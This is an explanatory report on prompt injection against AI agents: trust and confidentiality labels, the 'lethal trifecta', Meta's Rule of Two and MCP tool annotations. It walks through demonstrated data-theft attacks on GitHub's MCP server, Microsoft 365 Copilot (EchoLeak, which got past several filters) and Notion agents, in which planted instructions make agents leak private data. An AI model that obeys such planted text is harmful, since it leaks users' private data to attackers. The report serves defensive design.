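# Trust labels on tool outputs in AI agents, and the lethal trifecta of private data, untrusted content and external communication

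## How an agent comes to read text from strangers

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads what they return and decides what to do next. The tools may search the web, open files, read a mailbox or send a message, so the agent often reads text written by people its user has never met. Some of those people plant instructions in their text, and the agent may follow these as if they came from its user. A trust label records how far a piece of content can be relied on, given where it came from. Developers attach these labels to tool outputs so that an ordinary program, rather than the model, can decide which actions are still safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) named the most dangerous case, an agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

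### One turn of the loop

A language model takes in text and puts out text, so it relies on a surrounding program to do things like open a mailbox. Developers call this program the harness. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) counts the loop, the tools, the guardrails and the management of the model's input as parts of it. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and some arguments in an agreed format. The harness recognises the format, runs the tool and places the result, called the tool output, in the model's next input. The harness can also decline to run the tool. As the Microsoft researchers Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the application makes the final decision on whether a call runs, and a model's request to send an email is only text until then.

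Take an office assistant with three tools. The first, read_inbox, returns messages from the user's mailbox; fetch_page returns the text of a web page; send_email sends a message to any address. The user asks for a summary of the week's mail. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same steps serve for mail:

1. The harness gathers the first input: the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request.
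2. The model provider's software joins these items into one prompt and translates it into tokens, integers that each stand for a word or a piece of one. The model generates further tokens in reply, and here they spell out a call to read_inbox for the past seven days.
3. The harness runs the call. The mailbox returns, say, forty messages, and the harness appends both the call and its output to the conversation.
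4. The harness sends the whole conversation to the model again, now forty emails longer.
5. The model either writes its final answer or calls another tool. If one of the emails links to a meeting agenda, the next output may well be a call to fetch_page, and the process returns to step 3.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls in this way. In Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so that the provider can reuse computation it has already done. An email that entered at step 3 therefore remains in the input at every later step, including when the user returns to the same conversation the next morning and asks the assistant to answer the manager. By then the user has typed only two sentences, and other people wrote nearly everything else in the input the model uses to write its call to send_email.

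### What a role can and cannot do

Each message in the conversation has a role, a field that marks it as coming from the system, the user, the assistant (the model itself) or a tool. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, adds a developer role for whoever built the application. It ranks system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages. Tool messages have no authority, so the model should treat the text of an email returned by a tool as information and ignore any orders in it unless a higher-ranking instruction delegates authority to them.

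Respect for this ranking is a tendency the model learns in training, so it lacks the guarantee of a file permission, which an operating system enforces whatever the file contains. OpenAI's *Harmony Response Format* (2025), the message format for the company's gpt-oss models, shows why. Each message consists of a special marker, the name of the role or tool, a second marker, the content and a closing marker. All of these parts, including the text of the email, are tokens. The software joins them into a single sequence, and the model has no second input through which rank could arrive separately. The word "tool" therefore affects how the model treats the content only because of training. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the specification.

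Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tried to measure how much the tag matters. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different role tags, so that only the tags differed, and trained simple classifiers (probes) to recover the role from the model's internal activity. Then, in 200 real conversations, they put text written in the style of a user inside tool tags. Across four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the probes still rated that text 76–88% "user" and never more than 20% "tool". In a further 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the success rate was 2% where the planted request registered least as user text and 70% where it registered most. The models seem to judge who is speaking mainly by how the text sounds, which a stranger can control even though the provider controls the tags.

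The finding is limited because it comes from only four mid-sized models, and because a probe detects how a model represents a passage, which may not determine what the model does with it. Models can behave much better than the probe results suggest. In another of the paper's experiments, all but one of the models obeyed ordinary planted commands at most 2% of the time (the exception obeyed 26%). Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having memorised familiar attacks, and doubt that it reflects any real grasp of roles. Even if they are wrong about the cause, the resistance makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't rule them out, and attackers can choose their wording.

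A second weakness, which better training would not remove, is that a role records the channel through which text arrived, and the channel is a poor guide to the author. All forty emails come back in one tool message, including both the manager's note and the stranger's. OpenAI describes the user role as covering input from end users but also as a catch-all for data, and it lets developers submit "assistant" messages that the model never produced. According to Bolin, Codex puts a description of the current working folder under the user role. So a role is evidence, sometimes weak, about who wrote something, and it prevents nothing by itself. The same is true of a trust label that the model merely reads, because a label is binding only when the harness checks it and can refuse to run a call.

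### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in content that an agent reads, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was supposed to translate a text and instead followed instructions in the text. In September 2022, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) identified this as a security flaw and named it after SQL injection, a well-known attack on databases. A website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it builds a database command by joining its own wording to whatever a visitor typed into, say, the username field. If the visitor typed a command, the database runs that as well. The standard fix is the parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the visitor's entry separately, so that the entry can never become part of the command.

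Willison hoped that language models might one day accept instructions and data separately in the same way. One OpenAI model of the time already had separate fields for them, but instructions planted in the data field still worked. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying that the fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that comparing the two is dangerous because it encourages developers to wait for the same kind of cure. A database handles commands and data by different operations, and parameterised queries enforce that distinction. A language model handles both by predicting the next token. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy".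 In security, a confused deputy is a program with privileges that someone without them induces to act on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but on this view they can only make attacks on a language model less likely and less damaging, chiefly through safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. This is a judgement about present models and no one has proved it, but the results of Ye and colleagues offer some support, since they found that the boundary developers mark with tags is largely absent inside the models they examined.

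In Goodside's examples the person typing was also the attacker. Greshake, Endres and colleagues gave the first academic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). In this form, the attacker never touches the application but leaves instructions where the application will later retrieve them. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and on their own test applications. An attacker could publish the text on a web page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or send it directly, and the paper gives email to a personal assistant as an example. It also describes assistants that read mail, look up personal data and send messages, which few people had at the time. The indirect form is the main worry for agents, since users have little reason to attack their own assistants.

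Willison (2024) distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, which is an attempt to get a model past the safety filters its makers built into it. Prompt injection targets an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text, and without such joining there is no prompt injection.

### Who wrote this, and who may see it?

If the model cannot reliably tell one author from another, the harness has to keep its own record of where each piece of content came from and what it passed through. This record is called provenance. For an email, it might include the sender, the mailbox and the tool call that fetched the message. It is easy to neglect what the content passed through, but this matters when a colleague forwards a newsletter. The colleague appears as the sender, which shows little more than that they decided to forward it.

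A trust label reduces the provenance of data to a value that a program can check. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) uses the older name, integrity label, and allows two values, trusted and untrusted. The agent's own configuration, including the system message and the tool descriptions, starts out trusted, but data that a tool brings in from outside may be untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) traces security labels on data back to work by Denning in 1976, long before language models.

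Anything a person or program derives from untrusted content also becomes untrusted, and this inherited status is called taint. If the assistant condenses forty emails into ten lines and one of the emails came from a stranger, the summary is tainted, even though the model wrote every word of it. In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) define taint broadly enough to include cases where none of the stranger's words survive but they have influenced what the agent chooses to do next. They call a tool a source if its output may contain an attacker's text and a sink if calling it can affect security. In the office assistant, read_inbox and fetch_page are sources, and send_email is the obvious sink.

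While a trust label depends on who wrote the text, a confidentiality label records who may see it. The simplest version has two values, public and secret. Kim and colleagues also use a finer version that lists the permitted readers, so a draft contract might carry the names of two lawyers and a client. Neither label can replace the other, although some examples could suggest that private material is always reliable and public material always suspect. Costa and colleagues, for instance, describe a search of a company's internal database that returns confidential, trusted material and a search of the public web that returns public, untrusted material.

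Email is an exception because anyone with the address can write to a mailbox. The password only controls who can read it, though most people think of their mailbox as about the most private thing on their computer. Kim and colleagues therefore list an inbox query among the ways an adversary's text can reach an agent. The three tools of the office assistant compare as follows.

| Tool | Who wrote what it returns? | Who may see what it returns? | What does the call reveal to outsiders? |
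|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | Anyone who has the address | The user, plus the sender and other recipients of each message | Normally nothing |
| fetch_page | Whoever controls the page | Anyone, if the page is public | The requested address, to whoever runs the site |
| send_email | The mail system, which confirms delivery | The user | The whole message, to its recipients |

The tool in the first row, read_inbox, is also hard to label because it returns emails in a batch. Many of them would be easy to label individually. A sales pitch from a stranger is untrusted but hardly secret, since the stranger wrote it, and a salary letter from the personnel department is confidential but hardly suspect. The model reads the batch as one stretch of text before it produces its next call. A harness that puts a single label on that output has to mark all forty messages both confidential and untrusted.

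## The lethal trifecta: three capabilities that together let data be stolen

In June 2025, Willison defined the lethal trifecta as the three capabilities an attacker needs to steal data through an agent. The first is access to private data. The second is exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which attacker-controlled text or images can reach the model. The third is the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. A mailbox that is both confidential and open to strangers provides the first two.

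The attacker in this kind of theft has no account or password and has to work through the agent's access. Untrusted content lets the attacker give the agent instructions. Private data is what the attacker wants, and the agent can usually read it because the user needs it to. External communication lets the agent send the data to the attacker. The theft needs all three capabilities, so removing any one stops it, even if the model follows every planted instruction it reads.

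The removal has to be complete, though, and that is hardest for the third capability, external communication. Willison describes the ways a tool could pass data out as almost limitless. They include sending a web request to another program, loading an image, and showing the user a link to click. Any action that lets data reach someone outside is an outbound channel.

### Taking tools away from the office assistant

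The office assistant has all three capabilities of the trifecta through its tools read_inbox, fetch_page and send_email. The obvious remedy is to remove a tool, and the table shows what remains after removing each one.

| Tool removed | Private data | Untrusted content | Outbound channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The mailbox | Emails and web pages | Emails and page requests |
| read_inbox | Only what the user types or pastes | Web pages | Emails and page requests |
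| fetch_page | The mailbox | Emails | Emails |
| send_email | The mailbox | Emails and web pages | Page requests |

Only removing read_inbox breaks the combination, but an assistant that can't read mail is of little use in an office. Removing fetch_page isn't enough, even though most people expect trouble from the open web, because strangers can still write to the inbox and the assistant can still send the inbox's contents out with send_email. Removing send_email isn't enough either, because the model writes the URL of each page it requests and can put private text in it.

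A developer who wants to keep the mailbox therefore has to remove both of the other tools. The remaining assistant can only summarise mail, and even it can leak data if the window that displays its summaries loads images from the web. The developer could instead restrict a tool so that it no longer allows external communication, for example by letting send_email write only to the user, although lists of permitted addresses have had flaws too. Either way, the developer should count capabilities rather than tools, because one tool may provide two capabilities and the same capability may come from several sources.

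### Why the risk belongs to the session

Users often assemble the trifecta without noticing. They add tools from several suppliers to the same agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to agents. On the project's blog, MCP's maintainers recount a demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent had an MCP server for reading the calendar and a separate tool for running code on the user's computer.

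A calendar reader brings in text that other people wrote, but it can't open the user's files. An unrestricted code-execution tool can open files and contact other computers, but it doesn't bring in a stranger's text on its own. An agent with both tools has all three capabilities an attacker needs. The maintainers consider the code-execution tool the critical part, because a single planted instruction could make any agent with unrestricted use of the command line leak data. This is true whether the tool came through MCP or was built into the agent, but MCP makes it easy to combine the tools.

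The maintainers conclude that the risk depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. Whether a tool that searches email is dangerous depends on what else the agent can do, so a user can review each tool before installing it, correctly find nothing wrong, and still end up with a dangerous agent. For the same reason, descriptions attached to individual tools, such as MCP's tool annotations, can't establish whether the combination is safe. Connecting the tools at different times doesn't help much either, since an event description that the agent read in the morning is still in its input when the user connects a new tool in the afternoon.

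### Three leaks from 2025

GitHub hosts software projects in public and private repositories, and its official MCP server lets an agent read and change them with the user's own access. In Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner showed that this one server supplied all three capabilities. The untrusted content came from issues (bug reports or requests), which anyone can file on a public repository. The private data was in the private repositories that the user could access. The agent could send data out by opening a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.

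Invariant Labs built a demonstration account whose public project was a simple game, planted an issue there and asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent published details of the account's private projects, along with its owner's salary and plan to move to South America. The researchers used Claude Desktop, which by default asks the user to confirm each tool call, but they note that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Because every tool had worked as designed, Invariant Labs argued that GitHub could not fix the problem by patching its server. It recommended enforcing a rule outside the agent that limits it to one repository per session.

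GitHub has since changed the server twice. In August 2025 it began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access credentials, and blocking by default any calls that contain them. GitHub (2025) said this would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would probably have missed the salary and the plan to emigrate that the demonstration leaked, because neither is a credential. In December GitHub added a filter, on by default, that strips invisible characters and other hidden text from issues and pull requests. The filter does not remove instructions written in ordinary visible text.

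The December release also added an optional Lockdown mode, which withholds text written in public repositories by people who lack permission to change the code. This comes much closer to removing a capability, but it also interferes with some legitimate work. GitHub lists in its documentation jobs for which a project may reasonably turn Lockdown mode off, including sorting incoming issues and catching spam, which require reading what strangers write.

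The second case, EchoLeak, concerned Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), written for the security firm Aim Security, explains that the untrusted content was an email, which could come from any sender. Copilot looks up whatever seems relevant to a question, so the email could enter its input alongside internal documents without the employee opening it. The outbound channel was an image in Copilot's answer. The employee's browser fetched the image automatically, and the request for it carried the data, so the attack didn't need Copilot to have a tool for sending mail, which it lacked. The attack also got past a classifier meant to catch planted instructions, a filter on links and a list of sites from which the browser could load images.

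Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to the public vulnerability record at GCVE (2025), which also lists exploitation as "none". Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed the flaw affected no customers. According to the timeline Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstructed from public sources in *EchoLeak*, Aim Security reported the problem in January 2025, and Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May, a month before the disclosure. The details of the fix are less certain. Reddy and Gujral mention options to restrict Copilot's external communication in some contexts, and say that embedded images and a certain style of link were stripped from incoming external content, but they had no inside knowledge and tested nothing themselves.

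Microsoft (2025) described its defences that July, without naming EchoLeak. It said its general policy is to assume that some injections will succeed and to design systems so that those injections do no harm. In an earlier case, where data leaked through images, Microsoft blocked that route and then looked for variants of it.

Notion, an application for shared documents and databases, introduced agents with version 3.0 in September 2025. Within days, the security firm CodeIntegrity demonstrated a leak, described in The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025). The untrusted content was a PDF that looked like a customer feedback report but contained hidden text. The private data was a list of clients in the user's workspace. When the user asked for a summary of the PDF, the agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, collected the client data and sent it out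 through its web search tool. Willison explains in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* (2025) that the tool accepted web addresses as well as search queries. This made it an outbound channel, just as it did the office assistant's fetch_page, although most people would think of search as a way of reading.

By 22 September Notion had improved its detection of planted instructions and begun asking users to approve any suspicious or model-generated link before an agent opens it. Administrators can also turn off the agents' web access, which closes this channel. Notion now warns on its help page that the risk grows when agents can read third-party content, access private information and connect to external sources, and says that no system protects perfectly. PromptArmor, another security firm, found that the approval step was flawed because Notion's AI saved its edits to a document before the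 user had approved them, so data could leave while the warning was still on the screen.

All three were demonstrations by researchers, so they show that the thefts were possible but give little evidence of how often criminals attempt them. Willison told a journalist in September 2025 that "we've not yet had millions of dollars stolen because of this". His June post lists 14 earlier cases of the same pattern, beginning with ChatGPT in April 2023, and he writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the outbound channel. A vendor can do that for its own product, but not for a user who has connected that product to others.

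### Damage without a leak, and Meta's Rule of Two

The trifecta tests only whether data can be stolen, and an agent that lacks one of the three capabilities can still do a lot of harm. Microsoft gives the example of an assistant that an attacker induces to send phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages pass the usual checks for forged senders because they come from the user's account. An agent that can run commands might also run ones supplied by an attacker. Neither attack requires private data to leave. An agent needs even fewer capabilities to give false answers. An office assistant whose only tool is read_inbox could put the wrong bank details in its summary because a stranger's email supplied them.

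Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published at the end of October, extends the pattern to cover some of this. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

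Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as by deleting a file or paying a deposit. The second property is also broader than Willison's because it covers sensitive systems as well as private data. An agent that needs all three properties in a single conversation should not run by itself. It needs at least a person to approve its actions, or some other reliable check. Meta credits Willison and a rule adopted in 2019 by the developers of the Chromium browser, who avoid code that combines untrustworthy input, high privilege and a programming language prone to memory errors.

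Meta applies the rule to an email assistant similar to the one in this report. To drop [A], the assistant could process mail only from trustworthy senders such as close friends, though this fails if a friend forwards a stranger's message. To drop [B], it could run in a test environment with no real data. To restrain [C], it could send new mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it could research something on the open web, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

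One objection to the rule is that an agent with only two of the properties can still do damage. Meta's diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), labels each overlap of exactly two circles "Safe". But suppose an agent with [A] and [C] reads web pages and sends email from the user's account, but can't see the mailbox or any other private data. A planted instruction could still make it send the phishing messages in Microsoft's example.

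One possible reply, based on Meta's wording, is that an email account colleagues trust is arguably a sensitive system, so this agent also has [B] and the rule already forbids it to run unsupervised. Meta's examples of [A] with [C] fit that reading, since one is the test environment and the other is a research assistant whose browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins. The reply works, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Most systems whose state is worth changing are sensitive in this sense, so [A] with [C] is safe only where the changes don't matter much, and somebody has to judge that case by case. A developer who reads [B] as "private data" would wrongly conclude that the rule lets this agent run unsupervised.

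The objection is stronger against [A] with [B]. An agent that can neither act nor communicate can still mislead its user, which Meta sets aside as less consequential. That seems right for a bad restaurant tip, but not for the bank details. Meta's diagram uses the word "Safe", but Meta acknowledges in the text that agents that satisfy the rule can still fail, for example when a user approves a warning without reading it, and that the rule supplements older principles such as giving a program only the access it needs.

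### Is 99% protection enough?

Many of the agents people want need all three capabilities. Schneier (2025), in *Abusing Notion's AI Agent for Data Theft*, writes that the combination is "basically the point of AI agents". Meta concedes that its rule will fit some popular uses badly, such as background processes, where stopping to ask a person is disruptive or ineffective. Developers of such agents are tempted to keep all three capabilities and try to catch the attacks instead. Companies sell products for this, often called guardrails. Willison complains that vendors tend to claim these products catch "95% of attacks" or something similar. He writes that 95% is "very much a failing grade" in web application security.

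His reason is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt gets past the detector with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a detector that catches 95% of attacks, p is 0.05, and the attacker has a better than even chance after 14 attempts. With a detector that catches 99%, the attacker needs 69 attempts. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the better detector adds very little protection. Real attempts aren't independent. A defender who notices the first few can block the sender, but an attacker can learn from failures, test wordings in private against the same product and reuse a successful one on thousands of people. The detection rate is also measured on the attacks in the vendor's test set, and an attacker has no reason to choose from those.

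In September 2025 a leading article in The Economist, *Large Language Models and how to stop AI's 'lethal trifecta'*, argued that AI systems should be built with safety margins, as bridges are. Programmers are used to errors that go away once fixed, so they hope that more training data or a better system message will fix prompt injection too. Victorian engineers, who could not be sure of the quality of their iron, overbuilt instead, and many of their bridges are still standing. A bridge's posted weight limit is well below the load it could bear. Similarly, a company that must give an AI system access to secrets should at least not give it access to all of them.

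Willison (2025), in *How to stop AI's "lethal trifecta"*, agreed that software built on language models resembles physical engineering because the models don't behave the same way every time, but he rejected the conclusion drawn from that comparison for security. He argued that an adversary will find an attack that has a 1% chance of getting through, so a defense that works 99% of the time is inadequate and the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three capabilities.

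Engineers can estimate the loads on a bridge and add a margin because drivers aren't looking for its weakest rivet. An attacker does look for the weak spot, which undermines redundancy in particular. Two detectors that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss only 0.25% if their failures were unrelated, but an attacker will look for a message that both miss. EchoLeak is the best evidence of this, since Microsoft had several layers of defence and the researchers found a way through each.

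Some safety margins do hold against a deliberate attacker. The Economist advises withholding some secrets from the system, which limits how much attackers can steal however many times they try. Willison similarly recommends that any credentials a coding agent can see belong to accounts that are outside the live system and have strict spending limits. Microsoft makes a similar distinction between probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. It prefers deterministic defences and uses probabilistic ones where it has nothing better. It classes its own detector of planted instructions as probabilistic.

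Deterministic defences can still have gaps, because each one covers only the channels its designers thought of. Microsoft notes that if an outsider can see whether an agent has called a certain tool, the agent can leak one bit of information by calling it or not.

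## Labels declared by the tool: MCP annotations and openWorldHint

A harness can keep the three capabilities apart only if it can identify which tools supply them, and its developers usually didn't write those tools. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and the harness is its client. When the client asks for the available tools, the server lists each tool's name, its arguments and a description for the model to read. Since a March 2025 revision of the protocol, the server can also attach tool annotations, a few standard fields that the client can check without using a model to interpret them.

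### Four hints and their defaults

The `title` annotation is only a display name. The other four are true-or-false hints about how the tool behaves, and the specification gives each a default that the client should assume if the server omits the hint.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Assumed if missing | Possible use by a client |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation if true |
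| destructiveHint | The tool may delete or overwrite things, rather than only add them | True | Show a warning if true |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure if true |
| openWorldHint | The tool interacts with an open set of outside entities, such as the web | True | Check the output for untrusted content if true |

The middle two matter only for tools that aren't read-only, as Dumbris explains in *MCP Tool Annotations* (2026).

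Each annotation defaults to the riskier of its two values. A client that meets a tool with no annotations should assume that it can change things, may destroy them, could do more harm if called twice and interacts with the outside world. With the opposite defaults, a server whose author left out the annotations, by accident or on purpose, would get the lightest checks. The maintainers made annotations optional to keep servers easy to write. According to Dumbris, the pessimistic defaults were also meant to push authors to add annotations.

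Because the defaults are already the worst case, an explicit hint can only make a compliant client less cautious. Marking a tool as destructive changes nothing, since the client already treats unmarked tools that way, but the client may drop a check if the server marks the tool as read-only.

### What counts as the open world?

Three of the hints mostly help the client decide whether to ask the user before a call. The MCP maintainers single out openWorldHint because it concerns what a tool connects to and what its output might contain, so it matters after the call as well as before. A web search tool is open-world, while a tool that stores the agent's notes on the same machine is not. Before calling the search tool, a harness can check whether the query contains anything that shouldn't be sent out. Afterwards, it can treat the results as untrusted and apply stricter approval rules for the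 rest of the session.

The meaning of "external" varies between servers. For a server inside a company, it may mean anything outside the company's network, while for a server on a laptop, it may mean anything not on the laptop. A tool that searches the company's wiki is closed-world under the first definition and open-world under the second. The maintainers advise treating anything that counts as external for a given tool as a possible source of untrusted content.

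GitHub's developers ran into another ambiguity in the hint. One of them, omgitsads (2025), proposed in *Add open world hints for tools* that it be set to true on more than 60 read-only tools in GitHub's MCP server, because nearly all of them return text that users wrote. A reviewer asked whether this was right for projects (GitHub's planning boards), which might exist only inside paying organisations. The developer replied that a project's title and description are still free text, that whether the text deserves trust is a separate matter, and that otherwise the same question could be raised about every issue and private repository. This reading is defensible, but it makes the hint mean that a tool returns text people typed, which is different from where the tool reaches and whether strangers can write there.

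Another commenter on the same proposal noted that a missing openWorldHint already counts as true. The change still had an effect because some clients treat a missing hint differently from one set to true. The commenter recommended that servers always set the hint, including to false in the few cases where that is correct.

### Annotating the office assistant

Suppose one MCP server supplies the office assistant's three tools and its author wants to annotate them honestly.

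| Tool | readOnlyHint | destructiveHint | idempotentHint | openWorldHint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read_inbox | True | Not relevant | Not relevant | True |
| fetch_page | True | Not relevant | Not relevant | True |
| send_email | False | False | False | True |

The debatable entry is openWorldHint for read_inbox. True is the safer choice because this tool brings in most of the text written by strangers, and false would remove the warning from it. A tool author who considers where the tool connects could still reasonably choose false, since it contacts one mail server and opens one account.

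The entries for send_email look mild for such a dangerous tool. The maintainers advise authors to set destructiveHint to false on additive operations, and sending a message adds something without deleting anything. But a sent email can't be taken back, and a client that warns users only about destructive tools would not warn them before sending one.

The entry for fetch_page is correct but misleading. Fetching a page changes nothing the user owns, so the tool is read-only, but it can also send data out. Dumbris reported in March 2026 that Copilot in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, asked for confirmation before every tool except those marked read-only, so it would run fetch_page without asking. Other products used the same hint for purposes that have little to do with leaks. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran read-only tools in parallel, and ChatGPT's developer mode showed a "READ"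 or "WRITE" badge.

A harness can get more from the hints by combining them. Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, which describes work with GitHub, gives three example rules. The harness could always allow read-only, closed-world tools, allow read-only, open-world tools only when all the arguments are public, and ask the user to review destructive tools. The harness can also infer labels for a tool's output by assuming that anything in the arguments may reappear there. It then marks the output of open-world tools as untrusted and the output of tools that require authentication as private.

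These rules work fairly well for the office assistant. The mailbox needs a login and its tool is open-world, so the rules correctly label the tool's output as both private and untrusted. If the model then writes a web address influenced by those emails, the address counts as private and the harness refuses the call to fetch_page. This stops the leak but also prevents the assistant from opening the meeting agenda that a colleague linked to. None of the three rules covers send_email, which is neither read-only nor destructive. Microsoft wrote a separate policy for a comparable tool, which posts messages to a Teams channel. That policy compares the channel's members with the people allowed to read the content.

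### What the hints leave out

In the table above, read_inbox and fetch_page have identical annotations, although one reads the user's private mail and the other can send data to a stranger's website. Dumbris says this happens because no hint marks a tool that accesses sensitive data, and because openWorldHint covers both receiving untrusted text and sending data out.

The second gap causes trouble when the assistant reads the mailbox a second time. The conversation already contains private text from the first reading, so anything the model writes counts as private, including the arguments of its next call to read_inbox. Microsoft's rule for open-world tools would refuse that call, even though it reveals nothing to anyone new. If the author sets openWorldHint to false instead, the harness allows the call but no longer marks the emails it returns as untrusted.

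The missing hint for private data is harder to work around. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) points out that a tool marked read-only and closed-world could still read credentials from local files. Microsoft's inference from authentication might miss this, since a program on the user's computer can often open the user's files without a login. Taken literally, the rules would always allow the tool and wouldn't mark its output as private.

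Several proposals would add the missing annotations. SEP-1075, a Specification Enhancement Proposal (the formal route for changing MCP), suggests reads_private_data and sees_untrusted_content. Dumbris describes a March 2026 discussion of adding sensitiveHint for tools that handle sensitive data, egressHint for tools that can send data outside, and reversibleHint for actions that can be undone. Chrome for Developers (2026) already recommends a separate untrustedContentHint for tools that return user-generated or external content in WebMCP, a related system through which websites offer tools to agents. With separate hints, read_inbox would be marked for private data and untrusted content, fetch_page for untrusted content and sending, and send_email for sending only. A harness could then use these marks to detect the trifecta as it forms.

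A richer vocabulary would still describe the tool, and a tool can behave differently from one call to the next. In *SEP-1862*, Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) gives the example of a manage_files tool that can either read or delete. Its annotations have to cover the worst case, so the client warns the user about destruction even when the agent only wants to read. Under the proposal, Tool Resolution, the client would send the intended arguments to the server before the call, and the server would return annotations for that use. This would reduce needless warnings, but the annotations would still arrive before the call, and nobody can tell from a request for the past seven days of messages whether a stranger wrote any of them.

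### SEP-1913 and labels on results

The leading proposal for labelling the output itself is SEP-1913, *Trust and Sensitivity Annotations*, by Morrow and Robert Reichel of OpenAI. The maintainers say it grew out of gaps that the two companies found when running MCP in production. Morrow's summary lists five annotations that a server could attach to a result: sensitiveHint, privateHint, openWorldHint, maliciousActivityHint and attribution, which is a form of provenance. When a result mixes kinds of content, as a page of search results does, the server could annotate each item separately.

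Under the proposal, requests carry the marks too. In Dumbris's summary of the rules, sensitivity can rise during a session but never fall, a true-or-false hint stays true once any source has set it, and attributions accumulate. Suppose the mail server marks a salary letter as private and a sales pitch as open-world. Once the assistant has read both, its next request carries both marks and names both sources. If the assistant calls send_email on a different company's server, that server can read the marks and reject the call, in addition to anything the harness does.

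kapil8811, a developer from the MCP community, has submitted a first version in Python, *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*. It adds labels for where inputs and outputs go and how severe a tool's effects are, and it splits sensitive data into kinds such as health records and credentials. Its examples include a clinic's server with eight annotated tools. The submission reports passing tests but no trial against attacks, so it shows that the idea can be implemented but not how much it protects.

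### One label or one per item?

The standard isn't in place yet, but GitHub's MCP server can already label results if the client switches the feature on. It puts the labels in a general-purpose metadata field called _meta. The code's documentation, *Package ifc*, describes how GitHub judges each kind of content.

| Result | Trust label | Confidentiality label |
|---|---|---|
| File from a public repository | Untrusted | Public |
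| File from a private repository | Trusted | Private |
| Issues | Untrusted | Follows the repository |
| Published releases | Trusted | Follows the repository |
| List of a repository's collaborators | Trusted | Private |
| Security alerts | Untrusted | Private |

The collaborator list is private even when the repository is public, because only people with permission to change the code can see it. Security alerts are untrusted even though GitHub generates them, because they quote code or advisories that an attacker may have influenced. A client could hardly make these judgements from outside, which is the best argument for letting servers do the labelling. People can still disagree about the labels. Microsoft's account of the same project describes issues from private repositories as trusted, while the documentation treats all issues as something an attacker could control.

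A search can return issues from many repositories at once. GitHub chose to put one label on the whole result, although SEP-1913 would allow a separate label for each item. According to the documentation, this is because the items enter the model's input together, and the model can copy any of them anywhere. If one item were labelled "public", the harness might release text that also contains something from a private item. Separate labels are useful only if the harness can keep the items apart and send them to different places. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, allows a label on every item and can withhold untrusted items from the main model.

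Combining labels is also easy to get wrong. In May, the GitHub developer gokhanarkan proposed in *Add ifc label for search_issues tool* (2026) that the whole result should be public if any matching repository was public. A reviewer objected that a reader must have permission to see every private repository in the result. If Alice and Bob can read one private repository, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read the combined result. Adding a public repository doesn't change this, because Bob can already read it. The developer reversed the rule before the code was merged the next day.

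Under the first version, one public match would have made private issues look safe to publish, the kind of leak Invariant Labs had demonstrated on GitHub's server a year earlier. The developer who made this mistake was careful, didn't intend to deceive anyone, and had written tests, one of which carried the note "public wins". The same change omitted the label if GitHub couldn't determine a repository's visibility. That avoids a wrong label, but it is safe only if the client treats an unlabelled result as the worst case.

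### The state of the standard in late 2026

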